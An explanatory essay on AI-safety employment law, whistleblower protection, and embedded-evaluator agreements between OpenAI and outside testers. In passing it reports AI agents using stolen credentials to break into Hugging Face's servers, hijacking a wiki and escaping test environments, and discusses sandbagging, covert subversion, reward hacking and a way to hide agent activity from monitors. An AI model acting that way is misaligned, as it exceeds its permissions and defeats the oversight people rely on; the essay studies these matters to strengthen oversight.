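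The evidence on innovation is less settled. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared American states that changed their laws at different times. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce by a typical amount, companies obtained 16–19% fewer patents over the next ten years. Patents may be a poor measure of innovation in AI, where developers often keep their methods secret. The Department for Business and Trade also cites an FTC analysis in which a ban on non-competes would either leave research spending unchanged or reduce it by up to 8.1%.

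Employers argue that they will train staff and share secrets with them only if those staff can't take the benefit to a competitor. Some evidence supports the claim about training. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which moving from no enforcement of non-competes to an average level was associated with a 14% rise in training that taught or upgraded skills. Britain's competition authority found that workers with non-competes received only slightly more formal training than those without, and found no difference in other kinds of training.

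None of these studies is about frontier AI, and all of them treat faster innovation as a benefit. Someone who wants to slow AI down could read the results as an argument for non-competes, but that would be a crude policy because it would also keep talented people at the largest developers and stop some from leaving to start companies that sell safety tests.

### A researcher leaves a safety nonprofit

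Suppose a nonprofit tests AI models for deception. One of its researchers knows the answers to a private test, an unpublished way to get better performance out of models, and some secrets of a developer whose model she assessed. She accepts a job training models at a rival developer. Her contract requires three months' notice, which the nonprofit can make her spend on garden leave. She has also promised to keep the nonprofit's secrets and, for a year after leaving, not to recruit her colleagues or work for any AI developer.

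In San Francisco, an employee's promise not to work for a developer is void. This is true even if her employer is a nonprofit that has no commercial motive and doesn't compete with developers, because California's section 16600 covers any restraint on lawful work. The nonprofit may have broken the law by putting the promise in her contract. Her promise not to recruit colleagues would probably be unenforceable too. She could probably also leave without serving three months' notice, because most Californian employees may resign at any time and a judge would be reluctant to keep her out of a new job.

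A researcher who leaves a safety nonprofit is still bound by her promise of confidentiality. The nonprofit could get an injunction if she was about to hand over the answers to its tests, but it could not stop her from using what she has learned about how models behave in general. Damages would be a poor remedy, because they compensate the nonprofit only for its own losses. It may fear that its method will speed up AI development, yet have lost no money itself.

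A nonprofit can own a trade secret, because neither federal nor Californian law requires the owner to seek a profit. But the secrecy of the information must give it economic value. In 1986 a federal appeals court refused to protect the Church of Scientology's confidential scriptures as trade secrets because the church had claimed only spiritual value for them. In 1995 a federal judge in California accepted that a church could own trade secrets if they also had economic value.

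The unpublished method would probably qualify as a trade secret, since developers would pay for a way to improve their models. Potential value is enough, even if the nonprofit never meant to sell the method. The test answers might qualify if the nonprofit charges for its tests or if a developer could use the answers to make its model look better. A finding that is dangerous but commercially useless would not qualify, and only the contract would protect it. The nonprofit would also have to show that it tried to keep the information secret. If it let staff discuss the method freely with outsiders, its claim would probably fail.

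In London, the nonprofit could enforce the garden leave if it kept paying her salary. At a hypothetical £120,000 a year, three months would cost £30,000. It could probably also stop her from recruiting close colleagues for a reasonable time, though a year might be too long.

The ban on working for developers would be harder to defend in London. If the contract mentioned only "competing businesses", the employee could argue that a group that tests models doesn't compete with a company that builds them. Naming developers in the contract solves that problem, but the nonprofit must still show a legitimate interest. A general wish to slow AI down would probably not count, because it has little to do with protecting the nonprofit's own secrets or relationships. A one-year ban on working for any developer in any role also looks too broad.

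A court would be more likely to enforce a narrower promise. The nonprofit could ask her not to work on similar models for six months at direct rivals of a developer she had recently assessed. It could argue that developers would stop giving it access if its staff could immediately take what they had learned to a competitor. No English court appears to have decided such a case, and the nonprofit would risk paying both sides' legal costs if it sued and lost.

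The developer whose model she assessed may be in the strongest position to sue. It clearly owns trade secrets, it competes with her new employer, and it can afford a lawsuit. If she disclosed its secrets, it could sue her in either city and might also sue the nonprofit for failing to protect them.

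## When developers' staff share information with safety groups

A developer may have to sue an outside evaluator it suspects of leaking its secrets, but it can act faster against its own staff by dismissing them. Most employees in California have no fixed term of employment, so a company there can usually dismiss them without first proving that they broke a rule.

Developers' confidentiality agreements seldom distinguish between information that mainly interests competitors, such as a cheaper way to train models, and information the public has good reason to want, such as evidence that a model is escaping from its test environment. A single document may contain both kinds. Safety staff face this problem more than most staff, because they are often the first to see signs of danger and may need outside experts to interpret them.

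### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their *vested equity*, the stake in the company that they had already earned through their work. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content with the company or had signed.

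Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox published the terms in May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity, but Vox then obtained company documents that contained the threat and had his signature.

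Within days, OpenAI wrote to former employees saying that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff. The ordinary confidentiality agreements remained in force.

The company changed its terms because of bad publicity, and no court had ordered it to. Sayidali and colleagues think the law would have given Kokotajlo little protection. If he had signed the agreement, as it was designed to make him do, the public might not have heard about it until much later.

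### The right to warn

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

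They asked developers to make four commitments:

- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
- to let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

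The second commitment would have given outside safety groups a formal role. The fourth was the most demanding for developers, because employees would decide when the other methods had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one existed. OpenAI replied by pointing to its existing anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members, neither of which was independent of the company.

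OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for sharing information with outsiders. The details come mainly from his own account, as the blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had sent a document about safety and security to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He believed the real reason was a memo he had sent the board about weak security, but OpenAI denied that the memo was the reason. A similar dispute two years later involved more people and drew much more public attention.

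### The dismissals of October 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. OpenAI later gave METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, six days to examine its records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Critics thought the groups had received too little time and access. Altman made his promise of employee-like access on 12 September. On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which developers agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

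On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three worked on safety, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak, METR's technical contact for the inquiry, says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. He says a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR. He says the company told him this only orally and did not specify what he had said or when. He points out that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still developing its rules for the inquiry while he worked on it, and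 he says he did his best to follow them.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep chains of thought readable. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, kept his managers informed and discussed the work with board members and senior executives. He thinks OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

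Wang's case is different because her account does not involve an outside safety group. She says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email account for recruiting, then cited her use of that access as the reason for dismissing her. She had asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it remained in place. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive within minutes. Wang also finds the official reasons unconvincing.

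On 8 October, the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of a September article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, which OpenAI had never raised with them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with safety groups.

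OpenAI responded publicly on 9 October, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that each of them had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns.

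OpenAI would not specify what the three had done. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face inquiry. An employer can have good reasons to say little in public, such as protecting former employees' privacy or not revealing the secret again. Those reasons would not explain why OpenAI gave Korbak no details in private, if his account is right.

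### What remains disputed

According to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes these findings as the reported reason for the dismissals.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. People who are careful about security often use them, and Redwood had taken part in the inquiry alongside METR, so some contact between the two sides was to be expected. But disappearing messages make it harder for the researchers to prove that they shared nothing secret. Whatever the messages contained, a company investigating an AI break-in could reasonably insist that staff keep records of what they tell outsiders.

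Reports also differ on what the information was. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions suspected leaks of model designs. Either kind of information could be valuable to a competitor, but it could also matter for safety, since an evaluator needs to know how a system works to judge whether anyone can monitor it.

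The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR but told it more than he was allowed to. Balesni could have removed everything he thought sensitive but left in something that OpenAI considered secret. OpenAI could also have found a real violation and punished it more harshly than usual because it disliked the researchers' outside contacts. To determine what happened, an independent reviewer would have to examine the surviving messages, OpenAI's policies at the time and how it treated other staff who broke them.

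On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked for some of that evidence. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or speaking to safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information.

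The letter also cited a New York Times report that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release. If the report is true, this is a better example of a warning the public needed to hear than anything the three researchers are known to have shared.

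The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied, whether it has written the staff rules they requested, and whether any of the three has taken legal action.

### Who may report what, and to whom

Casar called the researchers apparent whistleblowers. The term fits awkwardly, because a whistleblower usually admits a disclosure and argues that it was justified, whereas Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny sharing any secrets. If a developer's employee did give an evaluator confidential evidence of danger, legal protection would depend on where the employee worked and whom they told.

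| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate |
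| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | A breach of state or federal law | A government body, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI companies' employees, and contractors in one version | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Federal authorities, Congress, or people in the company with power to act |
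| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors, trainees and job applicants | A breach of EU law in certain fields, including AI | The company's reporting channel, a public authority or, in limited cases, the public |
| UK whistleblowing law | Employees and many other workers | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or the concealment of one of these | The employer, a lawyer or an official list of bodies; other people under stricter conditions |

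SB 53 is a California law on the safety of advanced AI that took effect in January 2026. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the group of people the law protects. The law probably covers a researcher who tests models for deception, but it may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices the same danger. If it doesn't, the engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law and show that they reasonably suspected something illegal.

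SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe such a danger exists, but it could be hard to argue that an agent that has broken into one company's servers poses a danger on that scale, especially before anyone knows what it did there.

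The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would lower that threshold. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and also cover contractors. Both versions would protect warnings about serious dangers that are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone may speak up.

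Neither version had become law by August 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two AI safety bills by a fast procedure (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the amendment probably has a better chance than the separate bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

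In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects more kinds of people than the American laws, including job applicants and former workers. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has offered an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. But reports must concern a breach of EU law, so they would not cover a danger that the AI Act fails to address. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco also could not count on a European court to protect their job.

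### A warning sent to an evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco discovers that her employer has stopped monitoring its most powerful model during tests. She believes the model could escape and cause a disaster. She tells her manager, who does nothing. She then sends the evidence to a friend at METR without permission.

SB 53 would protect what she told her manager, provided her belief was reasonable, but not her message to METR, because METR is not a government authority and its staff are not employees of the developer. The same would be true under the federal bill and California's general law. On the OpenAI case, Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a law and AI research group, as saying that he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations.

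The message to METR could also weaken the protection she already had. If she showed that her warning to the manager had contributed to her dismissal, the developer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. The developer could cite her unauthorised disclosure to METR as that reason.

Developers may be able to give another reason for dismissing someone, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it is the true one. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI retaliated, but it shows why it matters so much which side bears the burden of proof.

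If she worked in Paris, the EU directive might protect her for posting the evidence online, but not for showing it privately to METR. The directive allows people to make information public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. A private message to an expert would usually do the developer less harm, but it is neither a public disclosure nor a report to an authority.

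UK law is more flexible, which matters for Google DeepMind's staff in London. A worker there who tells an outsider may be protected if they reasonably believe the information is substantially true and are not acting for personal gain. They must also have already told the employer or an official body, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances, including who receives it. An evaluator that specialises in the danger and keeps the evidence secure would probably be a more reasonable choice than a journalist. But no British tribunal appears to have decided such a case, so the worker would be taking a risk.

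An American employee can reduce the risk by speaking to a lawyer first. Federal trade secret law gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to their lawyer or a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The lawyer could then help the employee take the evidence to the attorney general. But this is slower than calling METR, and the officials who receive the evidence may not know how to interpret it.

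None of this affects information that a developer has authorised its staff to share. Korbak didn't need a whistleblower law to answer METR's questions within the limits of his job but, if his account is right, he had no reliable way to know where those limits were. A law protecting reports to evaluators might not have helped him much, because it would normally require evidence of a danger or a crime, and a technical contact mostly answers more ordinary questions.

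Korbak, Balesni and Wang might have a better legal argument based on what they said inside OpenAI. If one of them had warned managers or executives about a catastrophic risk, SB 53 could protect that warning even though it did not protect messages sent outside the company. That person would still have to show that the warning contributed to the dismissal.

### Trust, procedures and chilled speech

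OpenAI argued that its work requires "a high degree of trust". Developers can make a strong case for this. An employee who decides alone what is safe to share usually knows only part of what makes the information valuable. A detail about a company's servers may seem harmless to a safety researcher but help a hacker who already has the rest of the design. A set procedure lets someone else check the information before the employee shares it, and creates a record to consult if it later reaches someone who shouldn't have it.

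The threat of spying is also real. Free Press Journal reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Nothing connects the three researchers to that case, but a company that has just discovered a suspected spy will take unexplained messages to outsiders more seriously. Spies could also get information from a well-meaning safety group if its phones are not secure.

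Leaks can also damage safety work inside the company. Executives who expect safety staff to pass information to outsiders may stop telling them about new models until after the important decisions. Safety staff would then find fewer problems, and so would the evaluators who depend on them. This concern would apply even to a developer with no commercial secrets.

The reply is that harsh punishment for breaking unclear rules also silences people who have done nothing wrong, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. An employee who doesn't know where the limit is will stay well away from it, and may not ask an outside expert a question that the company would have approved. Wang thinks OpenAI's staff have learned that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with safety groups.

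Nobody appears to have measured this effect at OpenAI, and former employees in a dispute with the company are not neutral judges of it. But the effect is plausible whether or not the three broke a rule, because colleagues who do not know what they did cannot tell what to avoid. OpenAI could reduce the fear without naming anyone by describing the prohibited conduct in general terms, such as whether staff may use disappearing messages or send edited documents without approval.

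Critics also doubt that a developer will use its procedures fairly when the information is embarrassing. Nolan points out that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki, but disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents. But Nolan adds that the information the three allegedly shared may have been unrelated to such incidents.

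*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) is an opinion piece by three writers who between them have helped whistleblowers and worked inside a leading developer. They see a contradiction in promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for allegedly doing so. The contradiction is less clear than they suggest, because a bank can open its accounts to an auditor and still dismiss a clerk who sends the auditor customer files from a private phone. But the comparison favours OpenAI only if the dismissed staff could have known the rules and the evaluators could have got the information another way.

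### Who could receive a warning

Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups. It would be hard to decide which groups count, because anyone can set up an organisation and say it studies AI risk, and a competitor could fund one. A private group also has no official duty to keep the information safe or act on it. Regulators can at least use legal powers to demand more evidence and fix the problem.

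The argument for letting staff share information with safety groups is that these groups have expertise and can work quickly. An attorney general's office may have nobody who can tell whether a flaw in a monitoring system is serious, whereas METR could probably tell within a day or two. An employee who isn't sure what they have found may also want an outside expert's opinion before accusing their employer of endangering the public, and the expert might reassure them.

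There is a precedent for a narrower solution in Britain, where the government keeps a list of bodies to which workers may report particular problems more easily than to an ordinary outsider. Most are regulators, but the list includes the NSPCC, a children's charity, for reports about child welfare. A government could add a few AI evaluators to a list like this if they met security standards and had no financial ties to developers. This would answer Bullock's objection better than protecting disclosures to every group that claims to work on safety. It would also give the listed groups considerable influence, so someone would have to check how they used it.

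Developers could act without a new law. The EU directive already allows a company to appoint an outside organisation to run its internal reporting channel. A developer could appoint an evaluator and promise not to punish staff anywhere in the world who use the channel in good faith. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but could tell the board or a regulator if the company ignored a serious danger. The right to warn letter requested a similar arrangement in 2024.

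Such a channel would be for warnings. Staff who work with evaluators every day also need written rules that set out who may speak for the company, which subjects need approval and which messaging apps staff may use. The rules should also give the company a deadline for answering requests, because an employee who has to wait three weeks for permission when the evaluator has only six days of access will be tempted to send a private message.

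## Agreements that let evaluators work inside developers

An evaluator who works inside a developer has a contract that sets out what they may see, whom they may question and what they may publish, whereas an employee who sends evidence to METR without permission has to guess what the company will tolerate. The developer shows the evaluator records that outsiders don't normally see, and in return the evaluator accepts some limits on what they may say about those records.

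### What outside testers signed in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with groups that tested its models before release. The groups signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI said it reviewed their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The extracts define confidential information broadly, to include OpenAI's unreleased models, everything those models produce, any work an evaluator creates by using them, and even the terms of the contract. An evaluator who thought the terms too strict could therefore not tell the public what they were. Other clauses are milder. One lifts the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, and lets researchers publish results from the public version of a model. The extracts come from several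 agreements, so a given evaluator may not have signed all of them.

These arrangements still produced useful work. METR published a report on GPT-5 after OpenAI's review, and Apollo Research published one on an earlier model, o1. Some testers could read a model's chain of thought, which helped them notice *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Other outsiders ran no tests but reviewed OpenAI's methods for an experiment that few outside groups could afford to repeat. OpenAI had retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It changed the experiment in response to some of the reviewers' suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

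But outsiders often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company is using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs, and testing the finished model can't reveal these procedures. Apollo has an interest in deeper access, since evaluation is its business. But the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument, because the models escaped during OpenAI's own testing.

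### The four agreements of November 2026

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored the findings when making decisions.

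On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
- Transluce is to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked.
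- Goodfire is to study the insides of models to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

The table lists the agreements' main terms, based on descriptions by Apollo and Transluce and on quotations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A dash means the term is unclear.

| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
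|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | – | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Six weeks |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, some internal tests, many transcripts |
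| Payment | – | – | – | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Control of staff | Six people, who must tell OpenAI before substantive talks with employees it has not approved | – | – | OpenAI approves each person |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | – | – | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
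| Publication | Two reports | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | – | One report, with no results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer all outside assessors payment, in money or free use of its models, that never depended on the results. Some groups refuse the money on principle.

### Staff and scope

At the start of an assessment, OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Any company would want to check people who will read its unpublished tests, but it could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic and cite security as the reason. Transluce could guard against that by publishing how many of its staff OpenAI rejected and on which of the three grounds.

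The two sides then agree on what the evaluator will examine. Apollo is to assess four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert control, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Agreeing on the claims beforehand makes it harder for a developer to object later that the evaluator tested the wrong thing.

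Evaluators need very wide access to confirm a claim that something has never happened, though one clear example is enough to refute it. Suppose OpenAI has a million transcripts of internal use, and 20 of them contain an attempt at subversion. Evaluators who read a random 1% have about an 82% chance of finding none of the 20. If they read 10%, the chance falls to about 12%. Real evaluators would do better by searching for suspicious behaviour, but they could search only the records the company shows them.

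Apollo and OpenAI were already arguing about scope in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed Apollo had tried to influence the decision during talks. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess Apollo's four claims. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

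Apollo's complaint is understandable given OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage alone, which most readers would take to mean more than one model. But "selected" leaves the choice to OpenAI, and Chen's reference to initial access suggests that more could follow.

Meinke could complain in public partly because Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions of its work. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, the same complaint might have been a breach. Chen's irritation suggests that this right puts some pressure on the company, which is a good reason for evaluators to insist on it.

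METR has a different arrangement. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Because OpenAI chose the largest run, it is less likely to have picked a harmless one to show METR, though a serious problem could still go unnoticed in a smaller run.

### Access on site

Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices, and they may bring some of their own software and tests. They can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce intends to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how each refusal affected its conclusions.

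This makes it more awkward for OpenAI to refuse a request, though it still can. It also helps readers judge how much the final report can prove. If Transluce asks for the transcripts of a test and OpenAI says no, readers will at least know which transcripts Transluce didn't get.

Evaluators on site can also talk to the people who built the systems, who can tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may talk to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

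Apollo also may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI officially confirms the statement (an *attestation*) or Apollo can establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that one of OpenAI's monitors was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo could search the monitoring records for a two-week gap and publish the finding if there was one. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI might confirm it, or show that the engineer was wrong and the monitor had only changed its name. If OpenAI refused to do either, Apollo could report that it had asked for an attestation about monitoring and not received one.

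The rule has advantages. Employees often repeat things they have misunderstood, and an evaluator that published such a claim would embarrass both itself and the company. People may also speak more freely if they know their casual remarks won't appear in a report.

A request for attestation puts the source at risk because it reveals to OpenAI that somebody talked. If only three engineers knew about the monitor, OpenAI could probably work out who it was. The engineers may well be nervous about this after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. An evaluator can protect the source by looking for records first and asking about several weeks of monitoring at once. A promise from OpenAI not to punish anyone for honest answers to evaluators would protect employees better.

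### Redactions and disputes

OpenAI may request redactions, but Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. This is a considerable improvement on contracts that forbade publication without OpenAI's written approval. A company can delay a report for months by not answering when its approval is required, but if it can only request redactions, it has to say which passages it wants removed.

Redactions can weaken a report even when they leave every conclusion in place. Suppose Transluce concludes that one of OpenAI's deception tests misses a third of deceptive answers, and OpenAI removes the test questions and answers from the report as confidential. Readers then cannot check the figure, and if OpenAI disputed it, Transluce could not publish the evidence that would settle the matter.

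Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is sensible, but the most damaging evidence about a model will often be confidential too, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions may therefore protect it more than the rule does. Transluce has a similar right.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive the unredacted report.

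The last of these terms is valuable because it lets OpenAI's managers keep a finding from competitors and the press, but not from the committee responsible for oversight. Transluce describes the committee as independent. It is more independent than the executives, but it is still part of OpenAI. A regulator, or an arbitrator both sides had chosen, would be better placed to judge whether a redaction was fair.

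### Publication

OpenAI wants time to deal with problems before the public hears about them, and included this among the seven principles for outside assessors that it published in September 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). OpenAI's November announcement also provides for disclosure periods.

Computer security researchers have long followed a similar practice of telling a company about a flaw privately, then publishing after a fixed time, often 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. The delay keeps criminals from using the flaw in the meantime. This makes sense for a finding such as METR's at Anthropic, where anyone who knew about the environment variable could have hidden an AI agent's activity. There is less reason to delay a finding that managers ignored their own safety rules, because no attacker could exploit it and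 the delay would mainly protect the company's reputation.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. If Transluce discovers that such a model deceives its users and that OpenAI's tests fail to detect this, it can tell OpenAI and the committee, but not the public unless it finds the same problems in a released model.

OpenAI has some good reasons for the bar. Results about an unreleased model could reveal to competitors how capable it is and roughly when to expect it. OpenAI may also change the model before release, which could make published results out of date by then. But the internal use of unreleased models is one of the main reasons for having embedded evaluators. OpenAI could compromise by letting Transluce describe the problem without naming the model or giving its scores, for example by writing that a test failed to detect deception in a model OpenAI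 was using internally.

The 2025 contract extracts instead treated a model as non-public only if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed publication date, so an evaluator could wait for the release and then ask for permission to publish. That helps when OpenAI releases the model within a few months, but some internal models are never released.

### Later employment

OpenAI's agreements also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Nothing suggests that Mikita Balesni was lenient with OpenAI before he moved there from Apollo, but readers of an Apollo report may reasonably want to know whether its writers also hope to join OpenAI.

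The best rule for a cooling-off period depends on whether it is meant to protect the developer's secrets or the evaluator's independence. To protect its secrets, OpenAI would want to stop evaluators from joining Anthropic or Google. This requires a promise from the evaluators, which a Californian court would probably treat as a void non-compete. If the aim is independence, it is enough to keep evaluators from joining OpenAI, and OpenAI can do this without any promise from them by declining to hire people who have recently assessed it.

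Another solution, used in American accounting law, is to let an auditor take a job at a client but bar their former firm from auditing that client. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the bar applies if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

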